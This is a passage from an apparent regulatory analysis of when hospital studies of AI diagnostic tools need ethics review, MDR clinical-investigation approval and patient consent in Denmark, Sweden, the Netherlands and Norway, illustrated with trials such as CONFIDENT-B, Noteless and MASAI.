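The need for committee review is least certain in Denmark. The trial is hard to present as pure register research because its main outcome was how often the laboratory needed an extra test on the tissue. A hospital could still argue that the laboratory took and stained the tissue for diagnosis, and that the researchers only used the resulting reports.

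In Sweden, the reports alone would be enough to require ethics review, since they contained details such as earlier chemotherapy and the spread of the tumour. The Utrecht team describes the data as anonymised to the researchers, but Sweden would still require review if the hospital could link the data to patients.

### Whether changing the clinician affects the patient

The pathologists were the subjects of CONFIDENT-B, but the study could also affect patients, because the result of a lymph node examination helps decide whether a patient receives further treatment. The software seemed to change what the pathologists found. On ordinary slides, they detected 8 of 10 micrometastases (deposits smaller than 2 mm) with AI and 7 of 14 without it. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues count it as a strength that the AI contributed directly to diagnostic decisions.

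The design protected patients better than the choice of subjects did, because the laboratory still performed the extra stains whenever a pathologist saw no cancer. In the AI group, these stains revealed ten metastases that the pathologists had missed. In one of those cases, the pathologist had overlooked the software's outline of the tumour cells.

The protection did not cover false alarms. The laboratory did no confirmatory stain when a pathologist concluded that cancer was present, so if the software wrongly convinced the pathologist of this, the error would have gone uncorrected. The researchers consider this very unlikely, citing an earlier study of the same software in which one of three pathologists made such an error, in 1 of 102 cases. This is good evidence that the risk was small, but it does not support their statement that participants "were not at risk of any harm".

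A follow-up trial could affect patients more than CONFIDENT-B did. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose that laboratories using AI reserve the extra stains for patients who had treatment before surgery. In a trial of that policy, a patient whose micrometastasis was missed might not receive further treatment. CONFIDENT-B fell outside the WMO because its patients underwent no additional procedure. The same would be true of patients in the new trial, but a committee could still decide that the WMO applies, because CCMO also considers whether going without a procedure may infringe a participant's integrity. A hospital that cites CONFIDENT-B as a precedent should check whether its own study has an equivalent of the extra stains.

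### The Noteless study: quality improvement or research?

A Danish team avoided committee review on a different ground, by treating its project as quality improvement. *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* (Olsen, Harbig and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's study of an ambient scribe called Noteless in seven general practices. Hospitals use similar tools and face the same question of how to classify such projects.

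Twenty GPs each aimed to document 12 consultations in their usual way. They then had two weeks to get used to Noteless before documenting another 12 with its help. This produced 239 notes written without Noteless and 236 written with it. The GPs rated each note and estimated how long it had taken. Two outside physicians also rated the notes without knowing which involved AI.

The GPs' average rating for structure rose from 3.99 to 4.45 out of 5, and their estimates of writing time fell by about half a category on a five-category scale. Their rating of overall quality barely changed. The two outside physicians' combined scores improved, but they agreed poorly with each other, and one rated quality and structure slightly lower after the change. GPs could leave out consultations they thought unsuitable without recording why, so the two sets of notes may not be fully comparable.

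Olsen and colleagues write that, under Danish regulation, the project counted as a quality improvement initiative and did not need a regional committee's approval. They do not say who made that classification. They completed a data protection impact assessment and a data processing agreement before introducing the program. Patients received written and verbal information, could refuse without consequences for their care, and gave verbal consent.

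The current Danish criteria are in *Vejledning om forskel på forsknings- og kvalitetsprojekter* (2026), guidance from the Juridiske Arbejdsgruppe for Sundhedsforskning, a legal working group for the Danish regions and four university health faculties. The guidance distinguishes research from quality projects mainly by purpose and method. A research project has a precisely defined aim and uses repeatable scientific methods to produce generalisable knowledge. A quality project is meant to secure or improve existing care or workflows and to give the organisation local knowledge, though staff may still publish the results.

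The working group issued its guidance after the GPs had collected their data, and the guidance does not cover projects that obtain patient records by consent. Its definitions are still useful for examining the Noteless classification. Several features point to quality improvement: the practices already belonged to an established local quality group, the project concerned their workflow, and the researchers warn that the findings may not apply to other products or settings.

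Other features point to research. Olsen and colleagues wanted to add to the evidence on AI documentation in everyday primary care, a purpose that goes beyond the seven practices. They used blinded outside assessors and statistical tests, and related the results to the international literature. On balance, the project seems better described as research.

Even if the project had been called research, it might not have needed committee review. It consisted largely of questionnaires and ratings of notes and used no biological material, so the Danish exception for questionnaire and register studies could apply. But the GPs also introduced new software into live consultations, which arguably goes beyond a survey. A committee's written view on that point would have been stronger support than the label "quality improvement". The label would matter more in Sweden, because clinical notes contain health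 data and a research project using them would need review unless an exemption applied.

In Denmark, a hospital that relabels research as a quality project to avoid committee review also changes who may work on the project and what patients can refuse. When a quality project uses patient records without consent, the top administrative management of the hospital or clinic approves access. Patients can object to this use, but the guidance gives them no equivalent right for research. University researchers may take part in these quality projects only as paid consultants.

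### Proportionate review and the way around it

Hospitals regularly change forms, software and working methods, and sending every change to a committee would be impractical. A Danish committee has 60 days to decide on a complete application, and a request for more information can interrupt that period. The review could take longer than a small test of a new documentation tool. In Sweden, committee members do this work alongside ordinary jobs, and each division decides about 20 cases at a monthly meeting.

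Hospitals also have a legal duty to improve their services. NorCRIN points out that Norwegian law makes managers responsible for quality improvement. A rule that treated every measured improvement as research might discourage staff from measuring, which would leave patients less protected from a poor tool.

The concern is that the people who decide whether a project is "quality improvement" often benefit from saying it is, because they save time and avoid questions from outsiders. Without ethics review, patients lose an independent assessment of whether the risks are acceptable and whether the study can produce useful knowledge, as well as the views of people outside the health professions. When a regional Danish committee has to vote on a project, approval requires a majority of its lay members and a majority of its health professionals.

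Internal approval can be much lighter. According to NorCRIN, Norwegian project teams email a one- or two-page outline to a manager, usually the head of department, who can approve it by replying. A data protection officer also gives advice, but only on privacy and information security, so perhaps nobody outside the department considers whether an AI tool could mislead a doctor.

Publication does not reliably show that a project was mislabelled. According to NorCRIN, Norway's national research ethics committee considers that neither using scientific methods nor wanting to publish is enough to make a project research. DTU's *Projects without a health scientific purpose* explains that journals and funders may still want evidence of ethics review when national law does not require it. A team may then need a document showing why no committee reviewed its work.

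In Norway, a project team that is unsure whether its project is health research can ask the regional committee for a binding ruling. The committees handle these requests continuously rather than waiting for their regular meetings. NorCRIN also gives three questions for a first check: whether the aim is to improve local treatment, whether the project compares practice with an established standard, and whether patients receive anything other than ordinary care. The Noteless project would have had difficulty with the second question, because it compared notes from before and after a new product was introduced instead of measuring them against an established standard.

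The Dutch form for borderline studies serves much the same purpose. The Danish guidance sends doubtful cases to the legal department, which knows the law but works for the institution that wants to run the project. Sweden's new exemptions also leave the decision to the institution. The institution must document its assessment, and an inspector can check it later, but this is a weaker safeguard than a ruling from an independent committee. For an AI tool that could influence care, a short request to a committee is a small burden compared with discovering after publication that the study was unlawful.

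### Consistency and expertise

An independent ruling is less useful if another committee would have decided differently. Fellesorganet for REK, the joint body of Norway's regional ethics committees, wrote the criteria in *Kjennetegn som REK bør observere i spørsmål om kvalitetssikring vs. fremleggingspliktige prosjekter* (2011) to make the committees' decisions more uniform, while accepting that a grey area would always remain. The document does not measure how often the committees disagreed.

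Inconsistent results can also come from the law itself. Wahlberg, Bülow and colleagues (2023), in *Om betydelsen av etikprövningslagens syfte*, argue that it is often pure chance whether research relevant to the purpose of Sweden's Ethical Review Act, protecting respect for human dignity, needs a permit. Their criticism would hold even if every committee applied the act in the same way. It supports both reviewing fewer harmless data studies and extending review to risky studies that the current criteria miss.

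Danish law limits conflicting decisions in two ways. A trial at several Danish hospitals normally goes to one regional committee. The organisers can also appeal to the National Committee within 30 days. Neither helps if a team decides that its project is quality improvement and never applies.

Committees may also lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI study. Under the Danish act, they consist of people active in health research and lay members without a health education, and they must consult outside experts if they lack the necessary expertise. The act also requires a specialist assessment of studies involving adults who cannot consent, and a paediatric expert's assessment of intervention trials with children. It has no similar requirement for software, so a committee will consult an AI expert only if it realises that it needs one.

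The software in CONFIDENT-B outlines suspicious areas in red, orange and yellow, at settings of 95%, 80% and 50%. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues explain that these figures come from the neural network's output and do not express confidence in the usual sense, so a red outline does not mean a 95% chance of cancer. A committee member could reasonably assume that it does, and a committee that made this mistake could not judge whether the pathologists had received adequate instructions.

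### The five versions of the ultrasound tool

The review rules for Version 1, which analyses stored scans, differ across the three countries. It is outside the Dutch WMO because it uses existing files. In Denmark, the hospital should expect to notify an ethics committee of the project, since the scans come from diagnostic imaging and the model may find a disease that is not in the patient's record. In Sweden, it needs approval as research on health data unless an exemption applies.

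Hiding the output in Version 2 does not remove the Danish or Swedish trigger, and the Danish definition expressly includes data that accumulate during a project. Under the WMO, the need for review depends on what happens to the patient. An ordinary examination with software running in the background is probably outside the act, but an additional scan for the study could count as a procedure. In every country, the team needs a plan for what to do if the hidden output shows something serious that the clinician missed. The device rules may also require ethics review of this version, even if no national trigger applies.

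Version 3 shows clinicians a likely diagnosis during a trial of a device without CE marking. The hospital should plan for ethics review in all three countries, because the MDR itself will normally require it.

Whether an ethics committee must review Version 4, the skill score, depends on whom the trainees scan and what the researchers want to learn. CCMO says that a practical in which students carry out procedures on one another is not medical-scientific research, because it produces no new medical insight and no scientific article. A published trial of AI coaching therefore could not rely on that example, but it could still fall outside the WMO if the coaching did not infringe the trainees' integrity.

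A trainee's score is not health data, so it does not trigger Swedish review under section 3. The hospital still has to consider whether the coaching is a method that aims to affect the trainees. If the trainees scan real patients and the researchers keep the images, the study uses patients' health data and may need Swedish review, even though the researchers are only interested in the trainees. In Denmark, the images could bring the project within the rules on diagnostic imaging.

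Version 5 needs no research ethics review if the hospital uses the tool only for care. Checking its accuracy to keep the local service safe is quality work. If staff design the follow-up to produce findings for other hospitals, they are planning a new research project and have to apply the national test again.

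## When a study becomes a regulated clinical investigation

National law determines which research an ethics committee reviews, but the MDR defines a clinical investigation for the whole EU as a systematic investigation that involves at least one human subject and aims "to assess the safety or performance of a device". The rules for these studies are in Chapter VI of the MDR (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017).

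Norway is outside the EU but applies the MDR. *Programvare som medisinsk utstyr* (2025), a set of webinar slides on medical software from the Norwegian medical products agency (DMP), explains each part of the definition of a clinical investigation. A systematic investigation has a plan and a defined period, and a subject is a person who takes part. Safety means a demonstrable absence of unacceptable risk, and performance means the device's ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer has stated. A hospital's own ten-patient test can therefore be a clinical investigation, even if no company is involved.

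A study becomes a clinical investigation of a device when it assesses the device, not merely when it uses it. The main guidance is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2023), a set of questions and answers usually cited as MDCG 2021-6. It gives the example of a drug trial in which staff measure blood pressure. The trial is not a clinical investigation of the blood pressure monitor because it does not assess the monitor. It would become one if the researchers added an endpoint about the monitor's performance.

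A device that a study uses but does not assess must already be lawful to use, for instance because it has CE marking. A hospital team might want to know whether trainees learn faster with a diagnostic program that has no CE marking. According to the guidance, the team's only option may be to design the study as a clinical investigation, perhaps with the program's performance as a secondary objective.

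A usability test can also be a clinical investigation. Asking doctors to try a prototype's screens on fictional patients is unlikely to count as one, but the test may become one if it exposes people to risks from the device, or if poor usability could endanger patients. If a manufacturer decides that a usability test on people is not a clinical investigation, it should record its reasons in the technical file.

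### Choosing between Articles 62, 74 and 82

The sponsor chooses the route and files the papers. The sponsor is the person or organisation that takes responsibility for starting the study, managing it and arranging its funding, so a hospital can be one. The choice comes down to four questions:

1. Is the study a clinical investigation? If not, Chapter VI does not apply, although national research law and data protection law still may.
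2. Does the device have CE marking, and will the study keep to its intended purpose? The sponsor compares the manufacturer's instructions with the study plan, including the patients, the users and the part of the body. If the answer is yes, go to question 4.
3. Will the results support an application for CE marking, or an extension of an existing CE marking to a new use? If so, Article 62 applies. If not, Article 82 applies.
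4. Will the study put people through additional procedures that are invasive or burdensome? If so, the sponsor must notify the authority under Article 74(1). If not, Article 82 applies.

| Route | What the sponsor files | What the device authority does | Earliest start under the MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 62, class I or non-invasive class IIa or IIb | Full application | Checks that the application is complete and within the MDR's scope | After validation, unless national law says otherwise |
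| Article 62, class III or invasive class IIa or IIb | Full application | Assesses the study and authorises or refuses it | After authorisation, due within 45 days of validation, or 65 if the authority consults experts |
| Article 74(1) | Notification with the same documents | Receives the notification and can intervene | 30 days after notification |
| Article 82 | Whatever national law requires | Whatever national law requires | No EU time limit |

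A negative opinion from an ethics committee blocks a study on any of these routes if the opinion is valid for the whole country under national law. This is the minimum under EU law, and in a country where researchers need the committee's permission, they cannot start just because it has not issued a negative opinion.

The regulation and the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance differ on studies of CE-marked devices outside their intended purpose. Article 74(2) applies Articles 62 to 81 to these studies, with no exception for academic research, but the guidance places them under Article 82 if the results will not support CE marking. A hospital that wants to test a tool CE-marked for adults on children, purely for research, should therefore ask the authority before relying on the lighter requirements of Article 82.

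### Article 62: studies that support CE marking

An Article 62 application includes the clinical investigation plan, which sets out the objectives, endpoints and design, and the investigator's brochure, which summarises the results of earlier testing. The manufacturer also signs a statement that the device meets the MDR's safety and performance requirements, apart from the aspects under study. For AI software, this means testing qualities such as cybersecurity and reliability before the trial.

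If the authority assesses the substance of the study, it weighs the remaining risks against the expected clinical benefits. It also examines the sample size, comparator, endpoints and statistical approach, and how the device will be installed and maintained. It must refuse a study that cannot provide evidence of the device's safety, performance or benefit. The sponsor can appeal against a refusal. The assessors must be independent of the sponsor.

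The MDR contains much less detail about the ethics committee. National law governs the committee's work, but the MDR requires that at least one lay person take part and that the committee's procedures be compatible with those of the device authority. The MDR also requires both scientific and ethical review without drawing a clear line between them, so the committee and the authority may both ask whether a trial of an AI tool is large enough to answer its question.

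The authority has 10 days from receiving the application, or 15 with an extension, to say whether the study is within the MDR's scope and whether the file is complete. If something is missing, the sponsor has up to 10 days to respond, and the authority can extend this by another 20. The application lapses if the sponsor misses this deadline. If the authority misses its own deadline, the application counts as validated on the last day of the period.

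A study of a class I device, or a non-invasive device in class IIa or IIb, can start once the application is validated, provided that the ethics requirements are met. Many AI feedback tools qualify, because software that reads images taken from outside the body is normally non-invasive. A tool that diagnoses acute stroke is in class III, so its sponsor must wait for authorisation. With a complete application, this could take 55 days, or 80 if the authority uses every extension. Questions from the authority pause the count and can make the wait longer.

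Whether a study of a lower-risk device can use the quicker start depends on national law, because Article 70(7) lets countries require more than validation. A multinational study may therefore be able to start in one country while waiting for authorisation in another. Under the MDR as adopted, a single coordinated assessment becomes compulsory for all member states only after May 2027. Until then, it applies only in countries that agree to it, and the Medical Device Coordination Group said in 2023 that no coordinated procedure was yet available.

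Under this arrangement, the device's class has considerable influence over who examines the study. A hospital that classifies its software as class IIb instead of class III may avoid a full assessment by the device authority. The ethics committee may then be the only outside body that examines the design, so it should ask how the sponsor chose the class.

Updating a model during a trial can delay the trial. Article 75 requires sponsors to report, within a week, changes that are likely to have a substantial effect on participants or on the reliability of the data. They must then normally wait at least 38 days before making the change. The guidance generally treats a change to the device itself as substantial, and a large one may require a new application. A team that plans to retrain its model every month should either freeze the version under test or explain the planned updates to the authority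 at the start.

Article 61 requires a clinical investigation before CE marking for class III and implantable devices, with exceptions. Makers of other devices must justify the amount of clinical evidence they provide. *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score to guide that judgement for AI software. Devices with a high score would need extensive clinical investigations before approval, while makers of low-scoring devices could collect more of the evidence afterwards. Of the clinical experts consulted, 88% agreed that low-risk AI devices with a clear benefit could reach the market this way, with formal requirements for follow-up.

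### Article 82: academic and local studies

Article 82 covers clinical investigations with other purposes, such as an academic comparison of two products. It applies only some of the conditions in Article 62. The study must protect its participants, produce valid data, undergo scientific and ethical review, have a suitably qualified investigator and, as a rule, obtain informed consent. The device must also meet the safety requirements, apart from the aspects under study. Article 82 does not apply the requirement for authorisation by the device authority, the time limits or the EU rules on reporting adverse events. Each country adds the requirements it considers appropriate.

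Data from a study run under the lighter Article 82 route may carry less weight if a manufacturer later seeks CE marking. The manufacturer must evaluate all available clinical investigations and consider whether the researchers followed the Article 62 rules. Article 82 data remain usable, but the Medical Device Coordination Group says that sponsors of pilot studies should expect to use Article 62 and should apply under it if they are in doubt. A hospital that might license its tool to a company has good reason to follow that advice.

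Article 82 may also have applied to CONFIDENT-B, the Utrecht pathology trial that its researchers treated as outside the Dutch research act. They tested a medical device prospectively on patients' specimens, which looks like a clinical investigation under the MDR. If it was one, Article 82 required ethical review regardless of the threshold in the Dutch act.

The MDR definition requires human subjects, who need not be patients, so the trial does not fall outside it just because its subjects were pathologists. A better argument against needing ethics review is that an ethics committee reviews studies "in accordance with national law", which could let each country decide which studies need review. However, the preceding sentence in Article 62(3) requires ethical review of clinical investigations without any such limit. Anyone planning a similar trial should therefore check the MDR as well as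 the national research act.

### CE-marked tools and local validation

Article 74(1) applies when a study assesses a CE-marked device within its intended purpose and adds invasive or burdensome procedures. Invasive procedures include those that enter the body through an orifice, so an extra transvaginal ultrasound scan would count. Whether a procedure is burdensome depends mostly on the view of the person undergoing it. Pain, fear and disruption to daily life matter, and several extra hospital visits could be enough.

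Most studies of CE-marked AI tools add no invasive or burdensome procedures, because the software analyses an examination that the patient needs anyway. These studies therefore fall under Article 82 if they assess safety or performance. The guidance also mentions investigations that hospitals run independently of the manufacturer as possible Article 82 studies. However, the wording of Article 74(1) is not limited to manufacturers, so an independent study with burdensome extra procedures may still require notification.

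Hospitals often test a CE-marked product on their own patients before they introduce it. *Utvikling, testing og validering av kunstig intelligens (KI)*, an internal procedure at the Norwegian hospital Sykehuset i Vestfold, classes this validation as quality improvement. The product must be CE-marked, staff must use it for its intended purpose, and the test must not aim to assess its performance or safety. DMP likewise does not treat tests of CE-marked tools as regulated clinical investigations when they are done to validate a method or prepare for clinical use.

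The distinction is difficult to apply because a hospital that checks whether an AI tool finds fractures in its own X-rays is, in ordinary language, measuring the tool's performance. The most workable reading is that a local acceptance test checks whether the installation works as the manufacturer promised, while a clinical investigation produces evidence about the device itself. A protocol with a control group and a planned comparison of diagnostic accuracy is hard to describe as an acceptance test.

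### MASAI: a large trial of a CE-marked tool

A very large study can test a device that already has CE marking, as the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening did with the AI software Transpara. Researchers randomised about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read each mammogram, except those with the highest scores, which two radiologists read. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the trial.

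Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% in the standard group, without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI support had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

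MASAI began recruiting in April 2021, shortly before the MDR took effect on 26 May, so it is not a direct precedent for the current routes. Anyone repeating it would first have to check whether the software's instructions allow its score to be used to assign an image to only one radiologist. If they do, the trial would probably fall under Article 82, because the women undergo no procedures beyond ordinary screening. Otherwise, the trial would test the software outside its intended purpose and could need an Article 62 application.

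The Swedish ultrasound trial on the ISRCTN registry, by contrast, also needed approval from the Medical Products Agency. Under the MDR, a study's regulatory route depends mainly on the device's status and the purpose of the research, so a small test of uncertified software can face more device regulation than a screening trial of 100,000 people.

### Testing on stored data

Under EU guidance, a purely retrospective study is not a clinical investigation if it analyses a device's performance on existing data, separately from any decision to use the device on a patient. The Medical Device Coordination Group reasons that the patients were involved before the study began, so the study cannot change their care or expose them to new risks. DMP takes the same view of studies that use only retrospective data and do not affect the subjects.

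DMP's second condition matters for archive studies because DMP treats a study as involving subjects if its data will affect them. An archive study can reveal a missed tumour and lead the hospital to recall the patient. A procedure for rare unexpected findings probably does not turn an archive study into a clinical investigation, since the study's purpose is still to analyse old data. A protocol that uses the model to select patients for recall is different, because the model's output then directs their care.

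Retrospective results can still contribute to a later application for CE marking.

### Silent-mode testing

Silent-mode testing is harder to classify because the software runs on live patient data, but clinicians never see its output. MDCG 2021-6 does not address this kind of study separately, and its reasoning about retrospective data supports either treating the study as a clinical investigation or not.

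The argument for leaving silent tests outside the definition is that the output is hidden, so patients receive the same examination and treatment as everyone else. Exposure to the device is an important consideration in the guidance. If archive studies fall outside the MDR because they involve no exposure or added risk, much the same argument applies to a silent test whose output is reliably hidden.

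The case for regulation is that patients are involved while the study is under way, whereas archive research uses data collected earlier. DMP counts prospective collection of data from subjects as involving them, even if the software's output does not affect them. It also treats further training or validation of an existing algorithm as work on a medical device. Under DMP's approach, a silent test of diagnostic software is therefore a clinical investigation if it examines performance or safety. DMP describes the slides as its current interpretation, which may change.

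The planned Danish silent trial of fetal weight estimation is registered as observational, but that label does not determine its status under the MDR. In Norway, the prospective design of a study like this would suggest that it is a clinical investigation.

A hospital also cannot easily avoid DMP's test by storing scans now and running the model later. If the study plan already calls for collecting data from these patients, the collection is still prospective. The answer is less clear if the hospital stores routine scans for care and a researcher later decides to use them.

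The MDR's protections for vulnerable groups are the strongest reason to doubt DMP's approach. Article 66 allows a clinical investigation on pregnant women only if it could directly benefit the woman or her child. Similar conditions apply to minors and to adults who cannot consent, and Article 82 incorporates all of them. Hidden output offers no such benefit, so treating every silent test as a clinical investigation could prohibit one of the safest ways to test fetal ultrasound software.

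A protocol could partly solve this problem by having an independent person review the output and alert the clinician to serious findings. Participants might then benefit, but the test would no longer be completely silent, and false alarms could lead to unnecessary examinations. An archive study avoids the problem but provides little evidence of how the software performs with live equipment.

On balance, the argument from exposure fits the purpose of the rules better, but DMP's approach is closer to their wording. A hospital should ask its national authority before a silent test begins. If the hospital applies, the authority must decide whether the study falls under the MDR, and the sponsor can appeal a refusal made on that ground.

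### Norway's double application

According to Helsedirektoratet, a Norwegian hospital may apply to test an AI system that lacks CE marking if no suitable CE-marked product exists or if it considers the unmarked system appropriate. The device application goes to the medical products agency, known as DMP in Norwegian and NOMA in English, and the ethics application goes to REK KULMU, which reviews trials of medicines and devices.

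Rindal (2025), in *Etikkomitéenes rolle i vurderingen av kliniske utprøvinger under legemiddelforordningen (CTR)*, explains that REK KULMU consists of two national committees with nine members each. They belong administratively to the regional ethics committee for south-east Norway. Other health research projects go instead to one of the regional committees.

A hospital might want to test an AI tool for reading chest X-rays that is not yet CE marked, and use the results to obtain the marking. It would first settle the tool's intended purpose and risk class, then prepare an Article 62 application. It must send identical documents to NOMA and REK KULMU. If NOMA asks for changes while validating the application, the hospital, as sponsor, must make sure REK KULMU also receives the revised documents.

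If the tool is non-invasive and in class IIa or IIb, NOMA only validates the application, checking that the file is complete and that the investigation is within the scope of the MDR. REK KULMU is then mostly responsible for deciding whether patients should take part. For a class III tool, NOMA also does a full assessment.

For CE-marked tools under Article 74(1), the sponsor sends NOMA a notification instead. NOMA's *Clinical investigations which require a notification* instructs sponsors to email the notification until the EU's device database is available, and to apply to REK KULMU through a separate portal on the same day.

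Applying to both bodies takes more work, and neither can fix a weakness in the application to the other. But the two reviews serve different purposes, and sending both bodies the same documents reduces the risk that they approve different versions of a study. The agency and REK KULMU have written a joint guide for sponsors who are unsure where their project belongs, according to NOMA's *Introduction to clinical investigation of a medical device*.

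### Reporting harm during a study

Article 80 requires the sponsor of an Article 62 study to record every serious adverse event, whether or not the device caused it. A serious adverse event is, broadly, one that leads to death, a serious deterioration in health or harm to a fetus. The sponsor must also record device deficiencies that could have led to such an event if circumstances had been less fortunate, and any events the study plan identifies as critical to the results.

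The sponsor does not have to report every event it records. It must report a serious event to the authorities if the device, the comparator or a study procedure caused it or may reasonably have done so. It must also report potentially dangerous device deficiencies and any new findings about reported events or deficiencies. Reports are due without delay, by a deadline that reflects the severity of the event, and the sponsor can send an incomplete first report if it needs more time to investigate.

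It is hard to judge whether an AI tool caused harm. Suppose a program marks a scan as normal, a doctor agrees, and the patient later turns out to have had a bleed. The doctor might have missed the bleed without the program too, but a causal link is reasonably possible, so the sponsor should report the event. If the doctor spots the bleed despite the program, the patient is unharmed, but the program's error may still be a reportable deficiency.

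Read literally, the rule on deficiencies could cover many errors in a silent test, because only hiding the output kept them from influencing care. Reporting every wrong answer would overwhelm the authority with the data the study is meant to collect. The sponsor should agree in advance which errors are serious enough to report individually and which belong in the final results.

Studies under Article 74(1) mostly follow the ordinary incident-reporting rules for devices on the market. Article 80 applies instead if the sponsor establishes that a study procedure caused a serious adverse event. For Article 82 studies, sponsors must check national rules, and the manufacturer of a CE-marked product may have its own reporting duties.

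Authorities can suspend or end a study, revoke its authorisation or require changes. A sponsor that stops an Article 62 study early for safety reasons must tell the member states involved within 24 hours. When an Article 62 study ends normally, the sponsor must submit a report and a plain-language summary within a year, whatever the results.

### What the 2025 proposal would change

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 1023, the European Medicines Agency would help national device authorities coordinate their work, including on clinical investigations. This could reduce differences over borderline studies such as silent-mode tests, but authorisation would remain a national responsibility.

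A companion proposal, the European Biotech Act, would introduce a coordinated assessment for studies that combine medicines with medical devices or laboratory tests. At present, a trial in which experimental software chooses the dose of an experimental drug needs separate, complete applications under the device and medicines rules, even where the documents overlap. Neither proposal changes what a sponsor must file until it becomes law.

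### The five versions of the ultrasound tool

Version 1 is not a clinical investigation if the researchers only run the software on stored scans and the results do not affect patients. The hospital needs no device application for it, but the national ethics rules on data and diagnostic images still apply.

Version 2 probably counts as a clinical investigation in Norway, because the hospital collects data prospectively to assess how well the software performs. In other countries, the hospital should ask the device authority whether Version 2 counts and keep a record of the answer. If the patients are pregnant, it should also ask how the authority interprets the requirement for a direct benefit.

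Version 3 is a clinical investigation in every country that applies the MDR. The hospital built the tool for its own use, and the Medical Device Coordination Group says that studies of in-house devices can fall under either Article 62 or Article 82. Article 62 applies if the hospital wants the results to support CE marking; otherwise, Article 82 and the national additions apply. Under Article 62, a study of a non-invasive class IIa or IIb version could start after validation where national law allows it, while a study of a class III version would need authorisation.

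Version 4 is outside these rules if it only scores trainees and is not a medical device. If it coaches them during real examinations and qualifies as an accessory, a study of whether it improves their scans may be a clinical investigation. According to the guidance, the performance of some devices relates to the user, so the study is not outside the rules just because it measures trainees instead of patients.

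Version 5 is no longer part of a clinical investigation. The investigation ends with the last participant's last visit, unless the plan sets a different end. Extending the plan just to keep the tool running would not turn routine care into research, and a genuine extension would normally have to be notified as a substantial change before the investigation ends.

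## Consent from patients and when it can be waived

A clinical investigation normally needs informed consent from every participant. This is hard to arrange when a hospital switches on an AI feedback tool for a whole department. Some research teams put up notices and let patients opt out instead, but not every law allows this.

### Three kinds of consent

Consent to treatment allows a clinician to examine or treat a patient. Consent to research is a person's agreement to take part in a study. A patient can therefore agree to a chest X-ray and refuse to join a study of the software that analyses it. Under the GDPR, consent can also be a legal ground for using personal data, although a hospital may rely on a different ground. If an ethics committee waives consent to research, the hospital still needs a legal ground for using the data.

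Even legal reference sites confuse consent to testing with consent to data processing. The *Article 61* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the AI Act's rule on consent to testing but attaches the GDPR's definition, which concerns agreement to the processing of personal data. Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* attaches the AI Act's own definition, which concerns a person's willingness to take part in a particular test. The AI Act's definition is the right one here, because a patient who agrees to data processing has not thereby agreed to be a test subject.

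### Clinical investigations under the MDR

All three routes for clinical investigations under the European Union's device regulation require informed consent (Articles 62, 74(1) and 82). Under Article 63, a qualified member of the research team must interview the person, check that they have understood the information and give them adequate time to decide. The interviewer and the participant then sign and date the form, and the participant receives a copy.

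The information must cover the study's aims, benefits, risks and expected duration, the alternative treatments, compensation for harm, and the right to refuse or withdraw. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, but withdrawal does not affect the use of data the researchers have already obtained. Article 63 has no special rules for software, but a person can hardly understand the risks of a diagnostic tool study without knowing what the tool does and what happens if it is wrong.

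A legally designated representative decides for children and for adults who cannot consent (Articles 64 and 65). Researchers must still respect an explicit refusal from a participant who can form an opinion and assess the information. They may study incapacitated adults only if the study is essential for that group and they cannot get comparable data from people who can consent. A team that could test its scan reader on awake patients therefore cannot enrol sedated ones for convenience. A child who reaches the age of legal competence during a study must personally consent before continuing.

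In an emergency, Article 68 allows researchers to enrol a patient before seeking consent. The patient must be unable to consent because of a sudden, serious condition, and there must be no time to inform a representative and get their consent. The study must be possible only in emergencies, have the potential to benefit the patient directly, and add no more than minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. The investigator must also be unaware of any earlier objection from the patient. A trial that gives doctors an AI reading of an unconscious stroke patient's scan might qualify, but a silent-mode test would be unlikely to meet the direct benefit condition.

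Article 68 only postpones consent. Researchers must seek it without undue delay, and if the patient or representative refuses, the researchers must explain the right to object to the use of the data.

The MDR has no consent exception for studies that allocate whole departments or days instead of individuals. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which covers medicines, has one in Article 30. It allows some low-risk trials of authorised medicines, run in a single country, to inform patients and include those who do not object.

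### Real-world testing under the AI Act

The AI Act has its own consent rule for real-world testing, defined as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. According to the text in DATUREX's *Art. 61 AI Act*, organisers must obtain each participant's freely given, informed consent before the test, document it with the date, and give the participant a copy. Unlike the MDR, Article 61 doesn't require an interview or a check that the participant has understood, and it has no emergency exception.

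Participants must also be told how to ask the organisers to reverse or disregard the system's output. This is difficult with a feedback tool, because a radiologist who decides to ignore a mark on a scan may still be influenced by it.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the real-world testing rules in the AI Act as first adopted applied only to the high-risk systems in Annex III. Annex III lists uses such as emergency triage, while medical devices come under Annex I. A hospital should check the text as amended in July 2026 before relying on that limit.

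### Studies outside both sets of rules

Consent rules for other studies are set by national law and are often more flexible. The Dutch Civil Code (Article 7:458) lets a care provider release patient data for research without consent if asking for it is not reasonably possible, or if the nature and purpose of the study make requiring it unreasonable. The research must serve the public interest and need those data, the provider must protect patients' privacy, and the patient must not have objected. In Sweden, the consent rules in the ethical review act cover research that involves a physical intervention or aims to affect participants, but they do not automatically cover research that only uses people's data.

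Committees and researchers can also choose an option between a signed form and no consent, such as the verbal consent used in the Noteless study.

### Why feedback tools strain individual consent

Consent rules are designed for cases where a researcher offers something to one person, who can refuse it, but many feedback tools are not used that way. In the CONFIDENT-B pathology trial, for example, the date determined whether a patient's specimen was processed by the software.

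Patients who refuse consent may still be affected by the tool. If software moves suspicious X-rays to the front of a queue, the others may wait longer, including those of patients who opted out. A hospital could exclude these patients' records from the analysis, but their X-rays would still be in the same queue.

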